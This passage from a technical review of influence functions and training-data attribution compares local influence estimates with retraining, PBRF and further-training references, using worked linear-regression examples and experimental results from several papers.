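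The flat directions that an early stop neglects also matter in real networks. Wang and colleagues sorted the directions of networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST by curvature. Influence scores that used only the steep directions had a clearly lower LDS. As the computation continued, the LDS kept rising after the steep directions had settled, because the flat ones were still improving.

### High-leverage points defeat the straight-line estimate

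The influence function puts A and B in the right order, but its estimate for A is 10% too low and its estimate for B is 50% too low. The size of the shortfall depends on the example's leverage,

h = x · (XᵀX)⁻¹x

where X is the matrix whose rows are the training inputs. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, explains leverage as the amount by which the model's prediction for an example moves when that example's own label rises by one. A shares w₁ with nine other examples, so its leverage is 0.1. B shares w₂ with one other, so its leverage is 0.5. C has w₃ to itself and a leverage of 1.

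For linear regression, the Newton step from the previous section amounts to a simple and exact correction:

true effect of removal = influence estimate / (1 − h)

This gives 0.20/0.9 = 0.22 for A and 0.50/0.5 = 1.00 for B.

Since the correction differs between examples, it can change their order. Suppose A's label were 6 and its nine companions' labels were −2/3. The trained model would be the same, but A's influence estimate would rise to 0.60, above B's 0.50, even though A's true effect would be 0.67 and B's 1.00. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of failure to challenge the common view that influence functions are accurate for linear models. It proves that, for a family of regressions in which only two examples depart from an exact linear rule, if those two have unequal leverage, some choice of their errors makes the influence function miss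 the most influential example.

The shortfall is larger when the scores measure an example's effect on its own loss, as in searches for mislabelled data. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives both the influence estimate and the exact change for linear regression. Its formulas, scaled to the loss used here, give an estimated increase of 0.5 for B and a true increase of 1.5. Removing B doubles the error on it from 1 to 2, and the loss grows with the square of the error. For A, the estimate is 0.40 and the true increase is 0.47.

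High leverage is normal when a model has many parameters relative to its number of training examples. In an ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) tested logistic regressions on images, sounds and emails. Their spam dataset has 3,294 features and 4,137 emails. An unpenalised linear regression of that size would have an average leverage of 0.8, and at that leverage the influence function predicts a fifth of the true effect. The researchers removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples at a time and retrained. Influence functions typically underestimated the effects, while scores divided by 1 − h, where h is a version of leverage suited to logistic regression, closely matched retraining in nearly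 every case.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also found that ordinary influence functions became accurate under strong regularisation, a training penalty on large parameters. The worked example shows why. A penalty of 4(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²) adds 8 to every curvature, and removing a training example doesn't change that 8. The estimate for B is then 1/10 = 0.10, close to the true effect of 1/9 ≈ 0.11. Damping doesn't help in this way because it changes only how the score is calculated, not the trained model.

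### A perfectly fitted point has no gradient

C has the largest effect under cold-start retraining, but both local methods give it a score of zero. Correcting for leverage does not help, since the formula gives 0/0. *Linear Model and Extensions* proves that an example with a leverage of 1 is always fitted perfectly, and that deleting it leaves the regression without a unique solution. Without C, every value of w₃ fits the remaining data equally well. Bae and colleagues note that gradient descent on a quadratic loss converges to the optimal solution nearest its starting point, so w₃ ends at 0 from a cold start and at 2 from a warm one.

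The influence function still underestimates C's effect when the solution is unique. Adding a very weak training penalty, 0.005w₃², gives w₃ one best value whether or not C is included. That value is 2/1.01 = 1.98 with C and 0 without it. Every assumption behind the influence function now holds, yet its estimate of the effect is 0.02, about a hundred times too small. C's gradient is now tiny rather than exactly zero, and its leverage h is 0.99, so dividing the estimate by 1 − h recovers 1.98. Warm-start retraining would also eventually recover the full effect, but at a learning rate of 0.05 it would need almost 1,400 steps to move w₃ halfway from 1.98 to 0.

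Neural networks also have training examples like C. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives the example of a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A network can learn to give the picture that label, but a network trained without the picture would not, and in this sense the first network has memorised it. Once the network has learned the label, the picture would usually have a small gradient, like other well-learned examples.

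Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call the resulting error a low-loss penalty. They trained a classifier to separate frogs from a second class made up of aeroplanes and handwritten zeros. Only 150 training images were zeros, against 10,000 photographs. The training zeros should have ranked as highly influential for test images of zeros, but existing methods consistently ranked them too low. Rescaling the scores to remove the penalty improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 25 times. Rescaling works when gradients are small but still point in a useful direction. It cannot recover C's influence because C's gradient is exactly zero.

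C does have a nonzero score at earlier checkpoints. At the start of training, w₃ is 0 and C's gradient is −2, as large as A's. Summing one-step scores over 100 full-batch updates, as in TracIn but for the query's output instead of its loss, gives C a total of 1.99, almost exactly its cold-start effect. C still ranks last, because A totals 10 and B totals 5. A's total is this high because the sum includes the 0.10 that A adds to w₁ at every update, even though A's nine companions lower w₁ by the same amount each time.

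### What a linear model cannot show

In this model an example's input is fixed, so the example acts on the same parameter in the same way throughout training. A neural network learns its own features, and removing one example can change what it learns from the others. A neural network's curvature also changes as its parameters change, whereas the Hessian in this model is the same at all parameter values.

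A small disturbance to the parameters also cannot grow in this model. At a learning rate of 0.05, later updates shrink it in directions where the loss is curved and leave it unchanged in the others. In a neural network, a similarly small disturbance can lead training to a different solution.

Training in this example is deterministic because it uses all the data at every step and always starts from zero, so each removal has a single effect. If w₃ started at a random value r instead, the cold-start effect of removing C would be 2 − r, which varies with the seed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) argues that this is normal in deep learning, where removing an example shifts a distribution of possible trained models.

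## Five sources of the gap in neural networks

In a neural network, the effects in the worked example occur together, and we can't separate them algebraically. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) showed that their combined effect can be large.

### Influence estimates that did not match retraining

Basu and colleagues began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and a network small enough to compute its exact Hessian. They trained it for 60,000 steps, then deleted one example at a time and continued from the trained parameters for 7,500 steps. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, influence estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the retraining results. Without weight decay, the Hessian was not invertible, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.508. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered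 the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered the correlation, and the largest curvature of the loss increased.

They then moved to image classifiers. For each network they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. These are the Spearman correlations with warm-start retraining, for networks listed roughly from shallow to deep:

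| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the match gets steadily worse as the networks get deeper. Weight decay improves the match for every network on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 two of the four networks match better without it.

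The result also depends on which examples the experimenter picks. For the small CNN trained with weight decay, the estimates were good for the 100 training images with the highest scores and much worse for 100 images with scores around the 30th percentile. Even among the top-scoring images, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted the retraining results as well as the estimates, so they trained the original model for two more epochs without removing any images. The loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing a single image.

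*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later questioned the experiments by re-examining the procedures used to validate influence functions. According to *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), Epifano and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to the design of the evaluation and argue that regularisation alone does not fix it. Bae and colleagues treated the mismatch as real and split it into parts.

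### From retraining to an influence estimate in five changes

They start with cold-start retraining and change one thing at a time until they reach the procedure that an influence function program actually runs. Below, θˢ denotes the parameters at which the original training stopped, whether or not it had converged, and z denotes the deleted example.

| Quantity | What it minimises | Starting point | Difference from the row above |
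|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Training loss without z | Original initialisation | |
| Warm start | Training loss without z | θˢ | Warm-start gap |
| Proximal warm start | The same, plus a penalty for moving away from θˢ | θˢ | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | Change in the model's predictions, minus the loss on z, plus the same penalty | θˢ | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearised PBRF | A quadratic approximation of the PBRF objective | θˢ | Linearisation error |
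| Influence estimate | The same approximation, solved inexactly | θˢ | Solver error |

Bae and colleagues call the first three differences gaps because each is the difference between the correct answers to two different problems. Only the last two are errors in the ordinary sense. The distance between the first row and the last is at most the sum of the five distances.

The warm-start gap arises because, as described earlier, the starting point helps determine which of many equally good solutions training reaches. Example C in the worked regression is a pure case, with an effect of 2 from a cold start and 0 from a warm one. Influence functions describe the neighbourhood of θˢ, so the warm start is their natural counterpart. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, support this with a theorem that doesn't need convexity.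 If the Hessian at a stationary point is invertible, a slightly changed loss has a stationary point nearby, and the influence function gives its position to first order. Nothing guarantees that retraining will end there. (Their own diagnosis puts most of the blame on the way training paths diverge, the subject of a later section.)

The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts like the penalty on distance described earlier. A damped influence function therefore estimates the result of retraining with that penalty. The penalty has the most effect in flat directions. In the worked regression, a penalty with λ = 1 would reduce the warm-start effect of removing B from 1.00 to 0.50, but the effect of removing A only from 0.22 to 0.20.

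Engineers can't leave damping out. Schioppa and colleagues found that the most negative curvature of their ResNet was about −5, while their regularisation was on the order of 0.0001. The damping term λ would have to be larger than about 5 to make the exact Hessian positive definite. A much smaller λ is enough with the Gauss–Newton matrix.

### The non-convergence gap and the PBRF

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which it predicts for every example, and the labels are 2, 2, 2 and 6. With squared-error loss, full training ends at the mean, 3. Without the 6 it ends at 2, so the effect of removing the 6 is −1. Now suppose training starts at 0 and stops early, at θˢ = 1. If we delete the 6 and continue training from there, θ rises to 2, and the measured effect is +1. The sign is wrong because the model had not finished fitting the other three examples, and the extra training moved θ up to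 their label.

Bae and colleagues remove this catching-up by replacing the training loss with an objective that θˢ already minimises. The proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, gives the θ that minimises

(1/n) × (sum of Dᵢ over all n examples) − (1/n) × ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2) × (distance from θ to θˢ)²

The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were. With yˢ for the old output on example i, y for the new one, and ℓᵢ for the loss as a function of the output,

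Dᵢ = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ) · (y − yˢ)

This is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss curve at y lies above its tangent at yˢ. For a loss that is convex in the output, such as squared error or cross-entropy, it is never negative, and it is zero when the output has not changed. For these two losses, minimising the first term means training on the model's own old predictions instead of the labels. The old model already fits those predictions, so it needs no further training to minimise this term.

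The second term removes the example z by favoring parameters that increase the loss on z. This effect is limited because z also appears in the first term. The nonlinear parts of the two terms cancel, leaving a constant push on the model's output for z, away from z's label. The third term is the damping penalty, which limits how far the parameters move.

In the example with labels 2, 2, 2 and 6, each Dᵢ is ½(θ − 1)². With λ = 0, the PBRF minimises ½(θ − 1)² − ⅛(θ − 6)², which gives θ = −0.67 and an effect of −1.67. The effect now has the right sign, but its magnitude is larger than that of the −1 difference between the two fully trained models. This is because the unfinished model is further from the label 6 than a fully trained one would be, so the loss on that example has a larger gradient.

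Linearising the PBRF means replacing the network and the removal term with linear approximations at θˢ, and the loss with a quadratic approximation. The resulting minimum is exactly the damped Gauss–Newton influence estimate. In the example, this estimate is −1.25. It is inaccurate because the linear removal term omits the curvature of the removed example's own loss, the same omission that causes errors for high-leverage points in linear regression. The error also grows when the network is strongly nonlinear near θˢ.

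The last source is solver error, which is purely numerical. It is the error left when a program computes the inverse iteratively and stops early.

### How large each term is

Bae and colleagues measured the five terms for logistic regression, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain networks of fully connected layers), an eight-layer autoencoder that reconstructs digits, four convolutional networks, and a two-layer transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. For each trained model, they chose 20 training examples at random and deleted them one at a time.

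If the original training took K epochs, the warm-start, proximal and PBRF runs each took K/2 more. Cold-start runs took K + K/2, with the same initialisation and, for the first K epochs, the same batch order as the original. The measure of distance between two models is the average distance between their outputs on the training data. These averages are comparable along a row but not down a column, because the outputs of different models have different scales:

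| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, 10% of MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, 10% of FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
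| AlexNet, 10% of MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, 10% of MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In most of the neural networks, the three gaps are far larger than the two errors, but their relative sizes vary greatly between models. For AlexNet, the warm-start gap accounts for nearly all of the total. For the transformer, which trained for only ten epochs because it overfits quickly, the non-convergence gap is the largest. Of these models, only the transformer has a sizeable linearisation error, about a sixth of its proximity gap. It is also the most similar to a modern language model, though far smaller, so the near-zero errors of the image classifiers may not carry over to large language models.

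Some of the averages are unstable. The warm-start gap for the MLP on MNIST has a mean of 0.208 and a spread of ±0.732, which suggests that a few of the 20 deletions account for most of the gap.

The large warm-start gaps conflict with a check by Basu and colleagues, who found that warm-start and cold-start retraining gave similar parameters and correlations. Bae and colleagues point out that earlier analyses used strong regularisation or trained to convergence, both of which shrink the warm-start and non-convergence gaps. People don't typically train neural networks in either of these ways.

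### What makes each term grow or shrink

Bae and colleagues then varied the setup for an MLP on a tenth of MNIST:

| Change | Terms that fall | Terms that rise |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network | Linearisation error | |
| Longer training | Non-convergence gap | |
| More weight decay | All five | |
| More damping | Linearisation error, solver error | Proximity gap |
| More examples deleted | | Linearisation error (sharply), warm-start gap |

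Wide networks behave more like linear models during training, which explains the first row. This is compatible with the finding that influence estimates match retraining less well in wider networks, because linearisation error is only a small part of the total mismatch. Weight decay makes the loss more bowl-shaped, so the starting point matters less and the linear system is easier to solve.

Every choice of λ involves a trade-off, as the row for damping shows. A larger λ keeps the model closer to θˢ, where the approximation is good, and makes the problem easier to solve, but it also moves the target further from retraining. Tuning λ until the numerical errors vanish may therefore produce a very accurate estimate of a model that has hardly moved from θˢ.

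The evidence on depth conflicts. Basu and colleagues found that depth mattered a great deal, while Bae and colleagues saw no strong relationship between depth and any of the five terms in networks with up to 15 layers. Hong and colleagues later found that deeper networks had a lower LDS for every version of the curvature matrix they tried, including the exact Hessian. Their networks were only 16 units wide, compared with 1,024 in Bae and colleagues' experiment, which may partly explain the different results.

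Deleting many examples raises linearisation error because the usual sum of individual estimates leaves out the curvature of the removed losses, which a Newton step would include. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) splits the group into clusters, keeps each cluster's estimated direction of movement, and chooses how far to move along each direction using an objective that includes the missing curvature. This method predicted the PBRF better than the plain sum did.

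### Do influence functions answer a different question accurately?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not fragile. In their view, influence functions accurately answer the question that the PBRF poses, and people had been comparing them with the answer to another one. The main evidence is how well the estimates predict changes in test loss. These are the correlations on MNIST, with Pearson first and Spearman second:

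| Compared with | MLP | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |
| Warm start | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| PBRF | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

The contrast is striking, but the individual correlations for retraining are unreliable because there are only 20 deletions. With so few, two unrelated sets of numbers will often have a correlation as far from zero as 0.4. A few extreme points probably produce the MLP's correlation of −0.55, since the Spearman correlation is 0.01, and an appendix to the same paper gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison. The data give no evidence here that influence estimates predict the results of cold-start retraining, or that the two are negatively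 correlated.

The high correlations with the PBRF are much less likely to be due to chance in a small sample. Even ResNet-20's correlation of 0.81 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.92. LeNet's Spearman correlation of 0.52 is less reliable.

The deleted examples were also chosen at random, and most training examples have little effect on any given test image. When Basu and colleagues tested only the top-scoring examples on MNIST, they got far higher correlations with warm-start retraining, up to 0.95 (Pearson) for their small CNN. Some of the near-zero correlations may therefore come from measuring very small effects, although effects of the same examples were detectable with the PBRF for the MLP and ResNet-20.

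Wei and colleagues object to the PBRF because they see its objective as "tailored specifically to be closer to influence functions". They prefer a more generic reference, further training, which compares continued training with and without the example. They also note that 20 deletions is few, and use 50 or 100 in their own experiments.

The objection about tailoring is reasonable. Bae and colleagues arrived at the PBRF by changing the retraining problem until it differed from an influence function only through linearisation and numerical error. An influence function is the first-order approximation of the PBRF, and deleting one example out of thousands is a small change, so a close match is expected. The match was still not guaranteed, since a network's output could have curved sharply enough near θˢ, or a solver could have failed badly enough, to ruin it. Neither happened for most of these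 networks. The experiment is therefore a useful check on the approximation, but it is not evidence that the PBRF measures what anyone wanted to know.

Bae and colleagues defend their reference by arguing that much of the change from retraining is a nuisance. If the original run stopped early, a retrained model differs from it mostly because it has trained for longer, and people asking about one example don't want to include that effect. The early-stopped model with labels 2, 2, 2 and 6 supports their argument, because the extra training reverses the sign of the measured influence.

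They also tested the argument without using the PBRF objective. In what they call two-stage retraining, they continued training once on the full data and once without the example, and used the difference between the two, so that the effect of longer training cancels. These are the Pearson correlations with influence estimates for MLPs, this time calculated with the exact Hessian instead of the Gauss–Newton matrix:

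| Dataset | Ordinary warm start | Two-stage retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Bae and colleagues offered both the PBRF and two-stage retraining to capture how influence functions behave, but two-stage retraining uses only the ordinary training loss. Subtracting the effect of longer training recovers a large part of the match on all four datasets. On Concrete, MNIST and FashionMNIST, much of the PBRF's advantage remains, and this remainder may well come from the tailoring.

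The nuisance argument covers only the non-convergence gap. The warm-start gap is often larger, and it can contain the information the user wants. In the worked regression, the PBRF gives training example C an effect of zero, because C's gradient is zero and the trained parameters already satisfy every term of the objective. But if the model had never seen C, it would output 0 instead of 2 on the query. Someone deciding whether a model learned a fact from a particular document needs the cold-start answer, and even a perfect estimate of the PBRF would mislead them.

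The PBRF also contains the damping value λ, so changing λ changes the quantity being estimated. Bae and colleagues used 0.001 for most of their models, while Wei and colleagues found that 0.01 matched further training more closely.

Which question a measure answers matters less for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled data. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the training images in a subset of MNIST, then ranked all the images by how much removing each one would change its own loss. The top 20% of the PBRF ranking contained more than 80% of the corrupted images, and influence functions did similarly well. A mislabelled image's label conflicts with those of similar images, and a local measure can detect this without reproducing the whole training run.

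Finding the source of a behaviour is a harder test. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-type language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. In each pair, they trained one model on all the data and the other on the data without any sentences containing a chosen grammatical construction or fact. They kept the test queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so cold-start retraining had already identified the relevant data. They then checked whether three local scoring methods ranked the withheld sentences highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but did not always contain the chosen construction or fact.

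### Solver error after better solvers

In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang and colleagues found that a more accurate solver often makes a large difference. It would make little difference if solver error were as small as the decomposition suggests.

ASTRA combines two existing ways of computing the inverse of the curvature matrix. LiSSA, the iterative method that Koh and Liang used, approaches the exact answer if it runs for long enough, but it can take thousands of steps because it progresses slowly in flat directions. EK-FAC gives an answer straight away, but its simplifying assumptions about the curvature leave an error that more computing can't remove. ASTRA takes iterative steps towards the exact answer and uses the EK-FAC inverse to rescale each one, so that steep and flat directions converge at more similar speeds. With suitable settings,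 its first step gives the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA against cold-start retraining with the LDS, using 100 random halves of each training set. For GPT-2 alone, this required fine-tuning 1,000 models. ASTRA beat EK-FAC in almost every setting and reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many of them. Averaging the scores from several models trained with different seeds often raised the LDS to 0.6. The improvement over EK-FAC was largest for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where EK-FAC scored 0.25 and ASTRA with averaging scored 0.6. EK-FAC relies on extra assumptions about convolutional layers, which probably explains its low score.

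The groups disagree partly because they counted different things. Bae and colleagues ran LiSSA for 5,000 or 10,000 steps, repeated it five times and tuned its scale for each model. Their figures show that solver error can be small with this much care. They don't cover EK-FAC or LiSSA runs that stop early, which many people use in practice.

The choice of distance probably matters too. Bae and colleagues measured solver error by how much the network's outputs on the training data changed. A direction is flat, in the Gauss–Newton sense, when moving along it barely changes those outputs. A solver could therefore make large mistakes in the flat directions, which are the hardest to solve for, with a measured error close to zero. The same mistakes can change the output on a query unlike the training data. This would fit the finding, described earlier, that the LDS keeps improving as the solver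 works through the flat directions.

Averaging over models trained with different seeds helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. On FashionMNIST, most of the benefit of ASTRA's more accurate inverse appeared only after averaging. Wang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate inverse limits attribution in some settings, while in others the limit is an assumption such as a single optimum, which averaging relaxes.

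Hong and colleagues wrote shortly afterwards that solver error "remains underexplored", and similarly examined the approximations to the curvature one at a time. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits and retrained about 5,000 models per setting. They started with the exact Hessian, replaced it with the Gauss–Newton matrix, then treated groups of parameters such as layers separately, then used EK-FAC, and finally K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its last correction. Cruder matrices generally gave a lower LDS.

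The steps that distorted the curvature matrix most did not always hurt attribution most. After 10 epochs of training, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix accounted for only 3.5% of the total error in the curvature but 72% of the total loss in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, it accounted for 5% of the LDS loss. The Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out terms proportional to the error in the model's predictions, so it leaves out a lot early in training. Bae and colleagues build this matrix into the linearised PBRF, so the error it introduces doesn't appear as solver error. It could be one of the larger sources of error for a model whose training stopped well short of convergence, as it usually does for large language models.

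## How far from the trained model local scores stay accurate

The decomposition by Bae and colleagues compares end points, such as the model after full retraining and the model that an influence function predicts. It doesn't show how many further training steps it takes for a local score to stop being accurate. Finding that out requires measuring an example's true effect after one more step, after ten and after a thousand, and comparing the score with each measurement. Wei and colleagues did this on six datasets.

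### Further training as a reference

Wei and colleagues had a particular user in mind: someone who downloads a finished model and has neither the training code nor any earlier checkpoints. This person can't repeat the training run but can continue it. The reference they propose, further training, starts from the final parameters θˢ and continues for t steps, once with the example z and once without it:

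effect of z on q after t steps = E[ B(q; θˢ trained t steps without z) − B(q; θˢ trained t steps with z) ]

E is an average over random orders of the data, and the two runs in each pair share the same order. If B is the query's loss, a positive effect means that training on z lowered that loss on average.

The subtraction is necessary because most networks have not converged when training stops. In the earlier model with labels 2, 2, 2 and 6, continuing without the 6 moved θ to 2 and gave a misleading effect of +1. Continuing with the 6 moves θ to 3, so the subtraction gives 2 − 3 = −1, which matches the difference between two models trained to convergence from scratch. Two-stage retraining makes the same correction but doesn't average over data orders.

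The average is necessary because the effect of one example is small and the order of the data changes the result. Wei and colleagues used 100 random orders. They also spread each removal over the whole epoch by subtracting ℓ(z; θ)/n from the loss of every minibatch, rather than deleting z from the minibatch that contains it. With minibatches of size b, an epoch has n/b of them, so the subtractions add up to 1/b of the loss on z. Since z has the same weight of 1/b in its own minibatch, the subtractions cancel its contribution over the epoch, and its position in the data order matters less.

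In their main results, they subtracted the average over all the leave-one-out runs instead of the full-data run. For some datasets, subtracting the full-data run had left an offset that was the same for every example but varied from epoch to epoch. The new results are less noisy, but a value of zero now means that an example's effect equals the average among the tested examples, not that it has no effect.

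To check the reference itself, they flipped the labels of 20% of the tested examples and measured how well one epoch of further training separated these from the rest. They scored separation as the probability that a random flipped example ranks above a random unflipped one (0.5 by chance). It was 0.995 for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, but only 0.76 and 0.63 for two tabular datasets.

### One-step scores lead early, then fade

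The worked regression shows what to expect in a simple case, because removing A has the larger effect at first and removing B the larger one later. Wei and colleagues measure agreement by cosine similarity, which treats the scores of the tested examples as one vector and their measured effects as another. It is 1 when the two are proportional and 0 when they are perpendicular. For A and B, it develops as follows:

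| Further steps | One-step score | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.99 |

The one-step score is perfect at first and gets worse as B overtakes A, while the influence function starts badly and ends almost perfect.

Wei and colleagues looked for such patterns in neural networks. They trained networks with two hidden layers on four tabular datasets: Concrete and Energy, which are small regression problems; FICO, a classification dataset from an explainable machine learning challenge; and Folktables, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They tested 100 training examples from each. They also trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on SST-2, testing 50 training examples from each. The BERT experiment alone needed 50 × 100 = 5,000 further-training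 runs of about 12 minutes each, or roughly 1,000 GPU-hours.

The comparison covered eight scoring methods. The dot product of gradients and their cosine similarity were one-step scores from the final model. The other six were influence functions that treated the curvature differently: LiSSA with the Gauss–Newton matrix, LiSSA with the exact Hessian, conjugate gradients (another iterative solver), EK-FAC, DataInf, and TRAK restricted to a single model.

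As in the regression, the one-step scores were among the closest to the results of further training at the start, then became less accurate at a rate that depended on the dataset. Wei and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls faster when the model is further from convergence, because its parameters move more during further training.

The influence functions only partly followed the pattern. With conjugate gradients or LiSSA, agreement held steady or rose as training continued, and on Folktables conjugate gradients eventually overtook the one-step scores. But within the training lengths tested, these methods never reached the one-step scores' highest similarity. In the linear regression, the influence function's late agreement is nearly as good as the one-step score's early agreement, so something else must be limiting the influence functions' agreement in these networks. A likely cause is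 that the curvature at θˢ no longer describes the loss once the parameters have moved.

DataInf is designed to use second-order information, but it behaved like a one-step score, with a similarity to the dot product that was typically above 0.95. Its formula subtracts a curvature correction from each layer's dot product, and the correction appears to have been small. The exact Hessian did consistently worse than the Gauss–Newton matrix, possibly because the damping was too small to cancel the Hessian's negative curvature. TRAK never approximated further training well. It normally averages over several models, but here it used only one.

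Damping probably explains part of the difference between one-step scores and influence functions. In the least-squares analysis described earlier, training for a time t (the number of steps times the learning rate) resembles damping of λ = 1/t. Concrete has about 1,000 examples, so an epoch with minibatches of 128 takes about 8 steps. At the learning rate of 0.03 used for further training, the matching λ is about 4 after one epoch and about 0.008 after all 500. Wei and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for LiSSA and conjugate gradients, which by this rule suits the end of the run but is hundreds of times too small for the beginning. They report that agreement kept improving as they raised λ, and they suggest using damping to combine the early accuracy of one-step scores with the longer-lasting accuracy of influence functions. However, no fixed λ can match every training length.

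The results were broadly the same with Spearman correlation as the measure of agreement. They were also similar with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of stochastic gradient descent, although with Adam the agreement for influence functions also peaked and declined on Concrete and Energy. Averaging over more data orders always improved agreement, and 10 or 20 orders gave most of the benefit of 100. A local score contains no randomness from further training, so comparing it with a single pair of runs makes it look less accurate than it is.

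The same scores had almost no relationship with retraining from scratch. On Concrete and Energy, the best similarity to further training was roughly 0.8, while the similarity to leave-one-out retraining was close to zero for every method. Testing against further training also changes the usual ranking of methods. As described earlier, EK-FAC scored far higher than the dot product on GPT2-small under the LDS, which relies on retraining, but the dot product is one of the best methods when the test is a short period of further training.

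### Lower agreement on images and text

The best similarity to further training was close to 1 on FICO and Folktables, but at most about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.4 on SST-2.

Wei and colleagues traced part of the difference to how the effects were distributed. On the tabular datasets, positive and negative effects were roughly balanced and varied in size. CIFAR-10 had many large positive effects and few large negative ones. On SST-2, almost every effect was near zero, and the same two training sentences, "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion", had the largest effects for nearly all test sentences.

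Because only two of the 50 effects are large, the cosine similarity depends almost entirely on how well a method scores those two sentences. A rank correlation instead depends mostly on the order of the 48 effects near zero, which may be largely noise. The low figures for SST-2 therefore show that the scores often miss the few examples that matter, but they are little evidence of how accurate the scores are for the rest. It is also unclear whether other sets of 50 sentences would give similar results.

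It is also not obvious when to stop further training. The effect of one example may be too small to measure if training stops too early, but with too much training the result applies to a different model from the one the user downloaded. Wei and colleagues do not settle how long to train, but suggest that the range over which local approximations remain accurate could help decide this.

### Exact answers that disagree

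An influence function may disagree with further training because it estimates a different quantity or because it estimates the same quantity badly, and the neural network experiments can't distinguish these explanations. To separate them, Li and colleagues used the logistic regression described at the start, for which they could compute each quantity almost exactly.

They trained it on 20,000 FashionMNIST images with a small penalty on large parameters, and refined the solution until the gradient's length was below 10⁻¹². They then ranked 1,000 training images by influence on each of 1,000 queries. As a check on a non-convex model, they repeated the comparisons with a small convolutional network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, using 500 queries and 500 training images. The table gives Kendall's tau first and then the share of images on whose sign the two measures agree:

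| Comparison | FashionMNIST, logistic regression | CIFAR-10, network |
|---|---|---|
| One step and five steps | 0.957 / 99% | 0.970 / 99.5% |
| One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 / 52% | 0.058 / 53% |
| Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 / 78% | −0.052 / 5% |
| Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 / 75% | 0.060 / 11% |

One gradient step and re-optimisation agree on whether an image helps or harms a query 52% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance. They weight the directions in parameter space differently.

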